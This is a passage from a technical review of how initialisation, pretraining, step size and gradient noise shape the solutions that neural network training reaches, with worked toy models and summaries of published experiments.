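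Training stops when s is large enough that w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. If α is large, a tiny s is enough, and the two brackets are close to 2s and 4s. So w₂ is about twice w₁, and the run ends near (0.4, 0.8), as linear regression does when started from zero. If α is tiny, s has to become large. Then e²ˢ is far bigger than eˢ, so w₂ is far bigger than w₁ and the run ends near (0, 1).

| Model and start | Solution (w₁, w₂) | Prediction for (1, 0) |
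|---|---|---|
| Linear regression from (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 |
| Linear regression from (1, 0) | (1.2, 0.4) | 1.2 |
| Diagonal network, α = 10 | (0.400, 0.800) | 0.400 |
| Diagonal network, α = 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | 0.394 |
| Diagonal network, α = 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | 0.097 |
| Diagonal network, α = 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | 0.010 |

Woodworth and colleagues prove the general version. If gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one that minimises

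Q(w) = α² Σ q(wᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

The function q(z) is close to z²/4 for small z and grows like |z| log|z| for large z. A large initialisation therefore leads to the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights (the squared L2 norm), and a very small initialisation leads to the one with the smallest sum of the weights' absolute values (the L1 norm). In the example, (0.4, 0.8) has the smaller sum of squares, 0.8 against 1, and (0, 1) has the smaller sum of absolute values, 1 against 1.2.

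The L1 solution tends to set most weights to zero, which helps when few inputs matter. If only r of d inputs affect the target, the L1 solution generalises from roughly r log d examples, while the L2 solution needs a number of examples proportional to d. With 10,000 inputs of which 5 matter, that is about 46 examples for L1 and 10,000 for L2, up to constant factors.

Woodworth and colleagues found that gradient flow reaches the perfect fit closest to the starting values of u and v when α is very large or very small, but not in between. Predicting the end point therefore requires knowing how the weights move, as well as where they start and which solutions fit perfectly. Even so, Q is an explicit formula, so nobody has to simulate the run.

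They found a similar effect in ordinary networks. On MNIST, they trained a network with 5,000 hidden neurons and multiplied the standard random starting weights by α. Every network fitted all the training images. The test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more, even though they chose the best learning rate separately for each α. A network whose hidden layer stayed at its random values had an error of 2.7%, so the networks with large starting weights gained very little from training the hidden layer. These networks were close to lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the network behaves as a linear model around its starting weights.

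The standard initialisation scale, α = 1, lies just below the transition in these experiments. Runs that differ only in their seed all use this scale, so comparing them would not reveal the dependence on scale.

### A head start for one weight

In the diagonal network, the solution can depend on the relative sizes of the starting weights as well as their overall scale. Suppose the weights for the first input start at 0.1 and those for the second at 0.001. The starting function is still zero everywhere, but the run now ends near (1.93, 0.04) and predicts 1.93 for the input (1, 0). The first input's weights start a hundred times larger, so they fit the example before the second input's weights have grown much.

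Dividing all the starting weights by 1,000 leaves the head start at a factor of 100, but the run now ends near (0.01, 0.995), almost as if there had been no head start. This happens because both weights have much further to grow and the exponent for the second input is twice as large. Woodworth and colleagues prove more generally that as the overall scale of the starting weights goes to zero, their relative sizes stop affecting the solution. Runs with small starting weights therefore reach similar solutions, which favour whatever the network learns fastest.

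*On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) adds that the balance between layers matters. In a diagonal network with separate input and output weights, initialising one layer with much larger weights than the other pushes training towards the lazy regime, just as a larger overall scale does. When the true function was sparse, balanced initialisations gave the lowest test error. This difference between the layers is the imbalance that gradient flow conserved in the two-weight model f(x) = abx.

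### Learning in stages

Growth in proportion to size also makes a network learn one thing at a time. Give the diagonal network two training examples, (1, 0) with target 2 and (0, 1) with target 1, and start it with α = 0.001. Each wᵢ then closely follows

dwᵢ/dt = 4wᵢ(yᵢ − wᵢ),

which is an S-shaped curve. The weight w₁ reaches half its final value at t ≈ 1.8, and w₂ does so at t ≈ 3.5. Each climb is short compared with the wait before it. Around t = 2.5, w₁ is already 1.99 and w₂ is still about 0.02, so the loss barely moves.

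During this pause the network is close to the point w = (2, 0) with u₂ = v₂ = 0. The gradient there is zero, because a weight of zero has a growth rate of zero, but the loss would fall if u₂ moved away from zero. Such a point is called a saddle point. The run began near another saddle point, where all the weights are zero, so researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle learning. The smaller α is, the longer the run spends near each saddle, although this time grows only like log(1/α).

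Adding layers makes the stages more distinct. If w = uᴺ, where N is the number of layers, then w grows at the rate N² w^(2 − 2/N) (y − w). With two layers, all small weights with the same error grow by the same percentage per unit of time. With three layers, a weight of 0.001 grows at ten times the percentage rate of a weight of 0.000001, so the ratio between them grows. Woodworth and colleagues found that a two-layer diagonal network can need exponentially small initial weights to approach the L1 solution, while moderately small ones are enough with three or more layers.

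Deep matrix factorisation is a richer version of the same model. It writes a matrix as a product of several weight matrices and fits them to the known entries in order to predict the missing ones. The singular values of the product, which measure how strongly it stretches each of its main directions, correspond to the wᵢ. When the weights start small, the strongest directions tend to emerge first, and training often stops with only a few of them in use, so the resulting matrix has low rank.

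Woodworth and colleagues tested the two-layer case on 10-by-10 matrices of rank one, with 60 of the 100 entries known. Training from small initial weights recovered the missing entries, while training from large ones left them roughly at their initial values. The transition came where α²k was about 1, where α is the scale of the initial weights and k is the number of hidden units. This puts the transition at an α of about 0.1 for 100 hidden units and 0.01 for 10,000, so a wider network needs smaller initial weights to escape the lazy regime. Their theorem for this model covers only a special class of measurements, so the matrix completion result is experimental.

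The order in which a network learns features matters when different features can fit the same data, like the features A and B described earlier. With the single example (1, 2), w₂ corresponds to A, because from any sufficiently small start it fits the example before w₁ has grown. In the run with two examples, the network also learns in stages, but it ends at (2, 1) whichever weight grows first.

### Implicit bias without path dependence

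In classification, the claim that the training algorithm prefers some solutions is clearly distinct from the claim that the solution depends on the path, though much of the literature treats them as one.

Suppose a linear classifier can separate two classes perfectly, and the loss is the logistic loss or another that falls exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident. The loss then never reaches zero, so the weights grow forever, and only their direction matters for the predicted labels. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent, from any starting point and with any sufficiently small fixed step, follows

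w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. As the weights grow, these nearest examples come to dominate the gradient, because the contributions of all the others shrink exponentially faster. The starting weights are a fixed amount in a total that grows without limit, so their share goes to zero.

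This implicit bias does not depend on the starting point, so two runs of gradient descent from different starts converge to the same direction. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam leads to a different direction, so the choice of algorithm still matters.

The end can be very far away, however. Let the single example (1, 2) now belong to the positive class, with loss e^(−z), where z = w·x. A run from (1, 0) keeps the part of its start at right angles to the data, which is (0.8, −0.4), so at any time

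w = (z/5)(1, 2) + (0.8, −0.4).

For the new input (−1, 1), the classifier's score is z/5 − 1.2, which is negative until z reaches 6, when the training loss is about 0.0025. A run from (0, 0) gives this input a positive score from the first step, so the starting point determines the label only until the loss is quite small.

The direction takes much longer to settle. It is 23 degrees from the maximum-margin direction when the loss is 0.01, 5 degrees away when the loss is 10⁻¹⁰, and within one degree only when the loss is about 10⁻⁵⁰.

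Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, found the same problem in diagonal networks. Although the starting scale α in theory has no influence on the final direction, a network with D layers and a large α behaves lazily until its loss falls to about e^(−cαᴰ) for some constant c. With two layers, doubling α raises that loss to the fourth power, for instance from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻²⁰. Some of the limiting behaviour appeared only at losses far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Real training stops long before that, which may be why the starting scale affected test error on MNIST even though those networks trained with a classification loss.

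### Pretraining on random labels

The theory so far covers linear functions. For deep networks, the most dramatic evidence comes from *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019). They made several copies of each training image, gave each copy a random label and blanked out a random part of it. They trained a network until it had memorised these labels, or came as close as it could. Then they continued training from those weights on the original images with the correct labels.

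Plain SGD trained a ResNet18 (a common image network with 18 layers) to 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, both from an ordinary random start and after pretraining on random labels. Test accuracy was 84.8% from the random start but 56.0% after the pretraining. The same pattern appeared with four architectures on four image datasets, and was weakest for the DenseNet architecture.

When SGD started from weights trained on random labels, it changed them by only about 20% of their final size, compared with about 95% from a random initialisation. It apparently corrected the weights just enough to fit the true labels and left much of the memorised structure in place.

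This is strong evidence that a network's predictions are sensitive to early intervention. It is not evidence of variance across seeds, since test accuracy from random starts had a spread of only about 0.2 points over five seeds, compared with the 29-point drop from the intervention. The experiment refutes the idea that the low-loss landscape leads SGD to a good solution from any starting point, but not the careful form of the landscape view, because a network that has memorised random labels isn't a draw from the usual starting distribution.

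In a 2021 reproducibility report, also titled *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Coelho, Carvalho and colleagues rewrote the ResNet18 experiment in different software and confirmed the accuracy results over five seeds. They could not reproduce some of the measures of network complexity, so the evidence that the bad solutions generalise poorly is stronger than the evidence that they are more complex.

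The damage depended on training with plain SGD. Liu and colleagues also tried every combination of three standard additions:

- data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the images
- an L2 penalty, which shrinks the weights a little at each step
- momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past steps to each new one

Their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 include the following test accuracies.

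| Training on the true labels | Random start | Random-label start | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% | 28.8 |
| L2 penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% | 4.2 |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% | 4.0 |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% | 0.2 |
| Augmentation and L2 penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% | 0.5 |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |

Any single addition removes most of the damage, and all three together remove it completely. Liu and colleagues emphasise regularisation, meaning measures that favour simpler solutions. But momentum alone nearly closed the gap, and it isn't usually a regulariser. At the setting they used, it makes steps along a steady gradient about ten times as long. They mention that a very large learning rate might also let SGD escape, but they chose not to test this. Someone who trains a network in the standard way would probably never notice from its accuracy that it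 had once memorised random labels.

### Warm starts

Wrong labels are an extreme intervention, but Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that training first on correctly labelled data can also do harm. They trained some networks on a random half of the training data and then on all of it, and others on all of it from the start. The two halves came from the same distribution, and both groups reached essentially the same training accuracy.

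On CIFAR-10, a ResNet trained with SGD reached 51.7% accuracy on held-out images from a warm start, compared with 56.2% from a random start. With Adam, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100 (35.0% against 41.4% with Adam) and almost absent on photographs of house numbers (93.5% against 93.6%). Logistic regression, which has a convex loss, lost at most one percentage point.

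A few epochs on the first half of the data were enough to cause damage. When new examples arrived in batches of 1,000, the gap grew as the data accumulated.

These are low accuracies for CIFAR-10. Ash and Adams used no augmentation and, in the basic comparison, a small learning rate of 0.001, conditions that seem to favour the effect. Some of the larger learning rates and smaller batches they tried closed the gap, but training then took as long as starting from scratch. The final weights also had little correlation with the warm start, so these settings apparently worked by undoing the first round of training.

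Penalties on the weights, penalties on overconfident outputs and training on deliberately perturbed images all failed to close the gap. Ash and Adams found a remedy, which they call shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, they multiplied every weight by a factor such as 0.6 and added a little random noise. The resulting networks matched the accuracy of those started from random weights and trained much faster.

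The remedy also suggests that the problem is an imbalance between the gradients from familiar and new examples. In a ReLU network without bias terms or normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights by 0.6 leaves the predicted labels unchanged but makes the network less confident. With three layers, the final scores are multiplied by 0.6³, or about 0.22. Before the shrinking, familiar examples produce tiny gradients and new ones produce large gradients. Afterwards, the gradients are closer in size. Two networks with different weights can therefore predict the same labels and still learn different things from the same new data.

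*Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) later repeated the warm-start test with several architectures, and the results varied between them. L2 penalties generally did better than a fresh start in most small networks, contrary to what Ash and Adams saw in their ResNet, but brought no advantage in the larger VGG-16. Shrink and perturb did well in VGG-16 and helped only marginally in the smaller networks.

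*Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) used a harsher warm start, with 1,000 epochs on 10% of the data. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, improved the warm-started network by 10.9 points and the fresh one by 10.1, so the gap caused by the early training barely narrowed. Testing a remedy only on the warm-started network is therefore misleading, because a general improvement can be mistaken for a reversal of the early training's effect.

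How abruptly the data change also matters. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that earlier work on networks losing their ability to learn assumed sudden switches between tasks. Networks kept more of this ability when the task changed gradually. Blending the old task into the new one also helped, even where the original switch was sudden.

### A brief penalty and a long pretraining

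The brief weight penalty from the debate over definitions was a much milder intervention than memorising random labels. That experiment used exact gradients to train a two-layer ReLU network, 500 neurons wide, to classify points in a small artificial dataset. The network learned one decision boundary without a penalty, another with an L1 penalty throughout, and a third when the penalty was removed after about the first 100 steps. The third boundary lasted for at least 5,000 further steps.

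The diagonal network offers a possible explanation. An L1 penalty shrinks the weights early on, so switching it off after 100 steps may amount to restarting from a smaller scale. In the earlier table, reducing the scale α from 1 to 0.1 changed the prediction for (1, 0) from 0.394 to 0.097. Still, this is one demonstration on toy data, and nobody measured how often the effect occurs or whether minibatch noise would remove it.

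At the other extreme, the first phase can make up almost all of training. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained language models on Python code, either from scratch or after pretraining on 24 billion characters of ordinary text. Pretraining helped a lot when code was scarce. A pretrained model with 40 million parameters that then trained on 300,000 characters of code did as well as a model trained from scratch on roughly 1,000 times as much code.

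Hernandez and colleagues found that pretraining hurt the smallest models when code was plentiful. They estimated how much code a model of each size needs to get within about 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited data. Small pretrained models never caught up with models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times that amount. The researchers call this ossification and compare pretraining to a bad initialisation that the model has trouble recovering from.

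Ossification is path dependence, but it differs from the choice among perfect fits. The affected models had about a million parameters and were trained on more than 100 million characters of code, so they were not overparameterised. They ended at a worse loss, not at a different solution with the same loss. Hernandez and colleagues used optimiser settings chosen for training from scratch on text, and didn't investigate whether better tuning would remove the effect. They say large models may behave differently.

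*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) found that more pretraining steadily lowered the loss on every dataset except one, the genome of a house cat. Harmful pretraining therefore seems to be the exception. This result doesn't contradict ossification, which appeared only when small models had more than enough data for the new task.

### Why a remedy may work in one experiment and fail in another

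The L2 penalty removed most of the damage from random labels but did not close the warm-start gap in Ash and Adams's ResNet. A rough explanation comes from linear regression, where the data never change part of the weights. An L2 penalty of strength λ multiplies that part by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where η is the learning rate, so about e^(−ηλt) of it remains after t steps.

Liu and colleagues used a penalty of λ = 0.0005 and a learning rate that began at 0.1. Without momentum, about 4% of the untouched part would remain after their 350 epochs on CIFAR-10. Momentum makes the steps effectively ten times larger, which would leave practically nothing. With the same penalty and the learning rate of 0.001 that Ash and Adams used, 95% would remain after 100,000 steps.

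This can't be the full explanation, because a ResNet isn't a linear model and Ash and Adams tried penalties of several sizes. But it implies that we can infer little about whether the starting point still matters from the use of weight decay alone, and more from the product of the penalty, learning rate and number of steps.

The distances that Liu and colleagues measured fit this account. With all three additions, the distance between the ResNet18's random-label start and its final weights was 12.4 times the size of the final weights. The starting weights must have been at least 11 times as large as the final ones, so much of the distance came from the weights shrinking.

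Larger steps may work for a related reason. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that random starting weights are designed to be easy to overwrite, whereas a warm-started network has to overwrite features it has already learned. It proposes raising the effective learning rate (the step size relative to the size of the weights) again when new data arrive. Shrinking the weights also raises this ratio.

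Noise can also remove the influence of the initialisation without a penalty term. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) train the diagonal network with random noise added to the labels at every step. Plain gradient descent from a large initialisation stays in the lazy regime and needs a number of examples proportional to d. With label noise and a small enough learning rate η, SGD leaves that regime from any initialisation, however large, and learns a function of r inputs from about r log d examples. This takes on the order of 1/η² steps, most of them after the network fits its data.

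## The view that gradient noise and step size decide

According to the noise view, finite steps and noisy gradients push the weights towards flatter solutions in networks more generally, as noisy labels do in the diagonal network. The starting point then matters less, and the outcome depends on settings such as the learning rate and the batch size.

This claim is mainly about which weights training reaches, because flatness is a property of the weights, not of the function they compute. Whether the predictions change too depends on the model.

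### Step size limits the curvature

Finite steps matter even without any noise. Near a minimum, the loss along any one direction is close to a parabola, hz²/2, where z is the distance from the bottom and h is the curvature. The slope is hz, so a gradient step changes z to

z − ηhz = (1 − ηh)z.

If h is below 2/η, the factor 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, and z shrinks. If h is above 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it on the other side. Gradient descent therefore can't settle at a minimum where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds 2/η.

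In the two-weight model f(x) = abx with target 1, a learning rate of η = 0.6 limits the curvature of stable solutions to 2/η = 3.33. Gradient descent therefore can't settle at (2.06, 0.49), where the curvature is 4.47 and small errors grow by a factor of about 1.7 per step. It can settle at (1, 1), where the curvature is 2.00 and small errors shrink by a factor of five per step.

Gradient flow conserves the imbalance a² − b², but a finite step multiplies it by

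1 − η²(1 − ab)².

The imbalance therefore shrinks whenever the output is wrong, unless the error is very large. Runs from (2, 0) give these results:

| Learning rate η | Limit 2/η | End (a, b) | Curvature at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | None | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.47 |
| 0.1 | 20 | (2.04, 0.49) | 4.42 |
| 0.4 | 5 | (1.83, 0.55) | 3.65 |
| 0.6 | 3.33 | (1.03, 0.97) | 2.00 |

With η = 0.6, the output swings from 0 to 2.4 and then to −0.48 before it converges, and these large errors remove almost all of the imbalance. Runs from (0.1, 0) end with a curvature of 2.00 at all of these learning rates. So the two starts lead to nearly the same weights only when the steps are large.

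The step size sets only an upper limit on the curvature at which a run can settle. If a run with η = 0.6 starts beside the sharp solution, with an output 1% too high, the error grows for several steps and the run then settles near (1.30, 0.77). The curvature there is 2.29, well below the limit of 3.33. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that such a gap is common in matrix factorisation, whereas deep networks end just below the limit.

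### The edge of stability

Deep networks end near the limit because their curvature tends to rise during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained many networks on full batches, and so without minibatch noise, and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. When they approximated gradient flow on a VGG image network, this eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. They call this rise progressive sharpening and don't know why it happens.

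With ordinary step sizes, the curvature rises to 2/η and then stays at or just above that value. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. This regime is called the edge of stability. In one small network with η = 0.01, the curvature reached the limit of 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. The swings grew until the loss spiked about 215 steps later, but the network recovered and kept learning.

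In another run, Cohen and colleagues waited until training had reached the edge and then cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300. The curvature immediately rose again until it reached the new limit, so the larger step size had been keeping it from rising further.

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews work that traces the recovery to the cubic term of the loss, which describes how curvature changes from place to place. On a parabola, the curvature is the same everywhere, so the swings would grow forever. With the cubic term, large swings along the sharp direction push the weights towards places with lower curvature. The two-weight model behaves similarly, since swings in ab shrink a² − b² and so lower the curvature.

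If training lasts long enough to reach the edge, the learning rate largely determines the final curvature, wherever training starts. With cross-entropy loss, however, the curvature usually drops at the end of training. Sharpening is also weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, so some runs may never reach the limit. Momentum of strength β raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, which is 3.8/η at the common setting of β = 0.9.

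Minibatch training has no such fixed level. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which larger steps and smaller batches kept the curvature lower. Huang and Deng conclude that SGD tends to reach flatter solutions than full-batch gradient descent with the same learning rate.

### Steps beyond the limit

Wang and Roberts (2024), in *Can Stability be Detrimental?*, tested whether steps large enough to cause instability also improve accuracy on new data. They trained 120 small VGG networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, again with full batches, and raised the learning rate until training diverged. Every network they compared had fitted more than 99.99% of its training images. Test accuracy barely changed until the learning rate passed the stability limit, then rose sharply, and fell again at the highest rates. The pattern was the same on Fashion-MNIST, but the gain was smaller.

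They propose that the sharpest directions of the loss rotate while training is unstable. They prove this for a simple model that multiplies weights together, and observed it in a trained network. They conjecture that the rotation lets the weights reach flatter regions. Their 2026 paper in the journal *Neural Networks* develops the same mechanism, and the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* summarises that paper.

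On an enlarged CIFAR-10 training set with fixed crops and flips, a ResNet20 reached 83.7% test accuracy with a learning rate of 0.1 and 87.3% with 3.2. Among runs that switched to a low rate once they had fitted 90% of the training images, those that began at 3.2 ended at 85.0% and those that began at 0.4 ended at 83.0%. These two groups differed only in the size of their early steps, so the gap between them is also evidence for the history view.

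### Slow drift along the zero-loss surface

When the learning rate is small, a run doesn't become unstable, but noise can still move it. Li and colleagues derive an equation for this movement under label noise. In the limit of small steps, the position Y on the surface of perfect fits follows

dY/dt = −(c/4) P ∇ tr H(Y).

H is the Hessian, and its trace, tr H, is the total curvature. P keeps only the part of the gradient that points along the surface, and c is the strength of the label noise. One unit of time is 1/η² steps. So the weights move along the surface in the direction that lowers the total curvature fastest.

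Gradient noise causes a steady drift even though it averages zero. If the loss surface is like a valley that widens towards one end, the noise keeps pushing the weights up the valley walls. On either wall, the downhill direction points mostly back to the floor but also slightly towards the wide end. The pushes back to the floor cancel, and the pushes towards the wide end add up. The gradient towards the wide end is proportional to the squared distance from the floor, which is on average proportional to η. Each step multiplies that gradient by η again, so the drift per step is proportional to η².

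In the two-weight model, suppose each step randomly adds or subtracts δ from the target. The multiplication rule for a² − b² still holds with the noisy target, so on the hyperbola the imbalance is multiplied on average by about 1 − η²δ² per step. The limiting equation gives the same rate. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the imbalance halves about every 6,900 steps, and a run at (2.06, 0.49) gradually moves to (1, 1). Reducing η to 0.01 increases the halving time to about 690,000 steps.

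In other models, the drift also changes predictions. One example is the diagonal network trained on the single input (1, 2) with target 2. The smallest total curvature at a perfect fit with weights (w₁, w₂) is 4|w₁| + 16|w₂|. This is 16 at (0, 1), which gradient flow approaches from a tiny initialisation, and 8 at (2, 0), the flattest perfect fit. Label noise therefore moves the weights to (2, 0), so the network predicts 2 for the new input (1, 0) instead of nearly 0.

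The theorem shows this forgetting only in the limit as η goes to zero, and the drift stays within one basin. Li and colleagues note that jumping to another basin should take a number of steps exponential in 1/η. For η = 0.01, ignoring constants, the drift takes about 10⁴ steps and a jump takes about 10⁴³. The early part of training could therefore still decide which basin the network ends up in.

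The noise also has to persist after the network fits its data. If every training example has zero error, every minibatch gradient is zero and plain SGD stops. Label noise prevents this. Random augmentation, or a loss that never reaches zero, may have a similar effect.

### The entropic force

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, describe the push towards wide regions in the language of statistical physics. Let x be the position across a valley and y the position along it, with the loss

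V(x, y) = g(y)x²/2.

Every point with x = 0 has zero loss, and g(y) is the curvature across the valley at y. Random noise of equal strength acts in both directions. Its temperature T is, in this analogy, roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

The force along the valley is −∂V/∂y = −g′(y)x²/2. If x moves much faster than y, we can replace x² by its average at fixed y, which is T/g(y). The average force is then

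−(T/2) g′(y)/g(y) = −d/dy [(T/2) ln g(y)].

So y moves as if it had an effective potential V_eff = (T/2) ln g(y), although the loss along the valley floor is flat. In the long run, the probability density of y is proportional to exp(−V_eff/T) = g(y)^(−1/2), so a stretch of valley with four times the curvature has half the density. Physicists call the force from this potential entropic because it comes from the number of available positions and vanishes at zero temperature.

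Di Carlo and colleagues give the effective potential as T ln g(y), but their loss and variance lead to (T/2) ln g(y). Integrating exp(−g(y)x²/2T) over x confirms the factor of 1/2, because the result is proportional to g(y)^(−1/2).

With equal noise in both directions, the entropic force favours regions exactly in proportion to their width, so it agrees with the landscape view. Real minibatch noise is stronger in the sharp directions. Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, solve the same valley with noise κ times stronger across it than along it. Their result implies a density proportional to g(y)^(−κ/2), which matches the derivation above when κ = 1. When κ = 10, a stretch with four times the curvature of another has 1/1,024 of its density instead of half, a far stronger preference than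 volume alone would produce.

The slow drift that Li and colleagues describe comes from the same averaging. If the noise across the valley is proportional to the curvature, as label noise is, the average of x² no longer depends on y. The effective potential is then proportional to g(y), so their equation contains the trace of the Hessian rather than its logarithm.

Yang and colleagues also tilted the valley floor slightly, so that the point of lowest loss was not the flattest. With little noise, SGD went to the point of lowest loss. With noise above a threshold, it settled at flatter points with higher loss, and with too much noise it diverged. Di Carlo and colleagues use the entropic force to explain why SGD rarely moves between connected minima.

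### When noise leads to sharper solutions

These calculations suggest that SGD reduces curvature, but what it reduces is the size of its own gradient fluctuations. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, start from an earlier result that SGD with small steps approximately minimises

L(w) + (η/4) × the average squared length of a minibatch gradient.

L is the same for all perfect fits to the underlying function, so only the second term matters. This term weights each output's sensitivity by the noise in its labels, whereas the curvature counts all outputs equally. If some outputs are much noisier than others, SGD can reduce the total fluctuation by making the noisy outputs less sensitive to the weights and the less noisy ones more sensitive, which may increase the curvature.

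Xu and colleagues derive an exact formula for the final curvature in deep linear networks. As the noise view predicts, this curvature does not depend on the starting point. It is the lowest possible only if the label noise is equally strong and uncorrelated across outputs. Their simplest case has two layers and two outputs, with labels ten times noisier on one output than on the other. There, the formula gives a curvature about 2.3 times the minimum. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the sharpening stopped. Uneven label noise also led to sharper solutions in multilayer, recurrent and transformer networks.

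They suggest that this happens in language models because some words are much easier to predict than others. The theory assumes small learning rates, so instability at large learning rates might reverse the effect. Either way, the result weakens the claim that noise leads to flat solutions more than the claim that noise decides the solution.

### SGD against L-BFGS

If this view is right, a different optimiser should reach different solutions on the same landscape. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) compares SGD with L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature from past gradients and scales its steps accordingly. Such a step can land at the bottom of a parabola however steep it is, so the 2/η limit does not apply to L-BFGS.

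Researchers trained four small networks on MNIST from 75 random starts per optimiser and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. L-BFGS reached much lower training loss than the other optimiser, but when they stopped each run at its lowest test loss, the two did about equally well on new data.

Yu and Morozov then searched for low-loss curved paths between 300 pairs of solutions in each group and recorded the highest loss on each path. This maximum was lower for SGD solutions than for L-BFGS solutions in three of the four networks. The exception was an autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them. The L-BFGS solutions also had larger weights and were further apart.

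The optimiser clearly affects which weights the network reaches. But the experiment can't show that gradient noise is the reason, because SGD and L-BFGS differed both in batch size (64 images versus the full training set) and in how they compute their steps. Yu and Morozov infer from the paths that SGD solutions are flatter, but they did not measure curvature. The networks had only tens of thousands of weights for 50,000 training images, so they may not be overparameterised in the sense that matters here.

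### The dispute over flatness

Critics, including Dinh and colleagues in 2017, object that curvature can change while the function stays the same. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged but can change the curvature enormously. In the two-weight model, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both compute f(x) = x, but their curvatures are 2 and about 100. Flatness in this sense therefore can't be what makes a function generalise.

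Di Carlo and colleagues reply that SGD moves through the actual weights, so the Hessian with respect to those weights governs its path, even if it may be a misleading guide to generalisation. This seems right. A run with η = 0.6 can't settle at (10, 0.1), even though the function there is good. The objection counts against using flatness to explain generalisation, but we can still use flatness to predict where SGD goes.

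Sharp minima can also generalise better than flat ones. If the true function in the diagonal example is (0, 1), the correct fit has a curvature of 16 and is not the flattest. Evidence from trained networks is mixed. When Wang and Roberts varied the learning rate, flatter networks mostly did better. In preliminary tests where the networks differed in their initial weights, curvature could fail to predict which ones did better. Large steps may therefore improve accuracy for some other reason and lower the curvature as a side effect.

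Huang and Deng defend a connection between flatness and generalisation with the PAC-Bayes theorems, which the landscape view also uses. If the loss stays low under perturbations of the weights, a wide distribution of weights fits the data, which tightens the bound on that distribution's average error. But the bound is only an upper limit, so a sharp solution may still have a low error. The relation between the volume of a low-loss region and generalisation also depends on the amount of training data.

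### Training without minibatch noise

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping and colleagues matched the accuracy of SGD on CIFAR-10 using full-batch gradient descent with explicit regularisation. This refutes the strong claim that good solutions need random minibatches.

If full-batch training with an explicit penalty matches minibatch training, that only partly weakens the claim that the optimiser decides the outcome. In the formula that Xu and colleagues use, minibatch noise acts roughly like a penalty on large gradients, so an explicit penalty could plausibly have the same effect. Full-batch training also has a step size, which limits curvature.

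Wang and Roberts believe their large-step results replicate Geiping and colleagues' performance without the explicit regularisation. But their best accuracy, 87.3%, is far below the 95.3% that Liu and colleagues got from SGD with augmentation, momentum and an L2 penalty. Liu and colleagues used a larger network, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think step size alone can replace everything else.

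### A fork in the road or a golden path

In the experiments so far, networks trained on the same examples many times. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, asked whether noise matters when a network sees each example only once, as large language models often do. One possibility is a "fork in the road", where high and low noise lead to different regions of the loss landscape and different functions. The other is a "golden path", where both follow the route of noiseless gradient descent and noise only makes progress along it less steady.

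They varied the noise by changing the batch size and compared runs after the same number of steps. They trained a ResNet-18 on five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, a ConvNeXt on ImageNet photographs and a small GPT-2 on web text. For ImageNet, they approximated a single pass over the data with ten passes that used data augmentation.

When the networks saw the data many times, small batches eventually reached a lower test loss than large ones, which fits the view that gradient noise helps decide the solution. In single-pass training, large batches did better at every step, and small batches were useful only because each step took less compute.

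This alone doesn't establish a golden path, since low noise might lead to a different, better region. To test this, Vyas and colleagues started runs with small batches and later switched to large ones. The loss dropped quickly and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, sometimes with a delay. If the early noise had led to a worse region, the loss should have stayed higher. The networks' predictions also became similar after the switch, though their weights can still differ, partly because of permutation symmetry.

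Vyas and colleagues prove that, for a purely quadratic loss, the average position of SGD follows exactly the path of noiseless gradient descent. This is consistent with the drift and the entropic force, which both require the curvature to vary from place to place. They have no comparable proof for deep networks.

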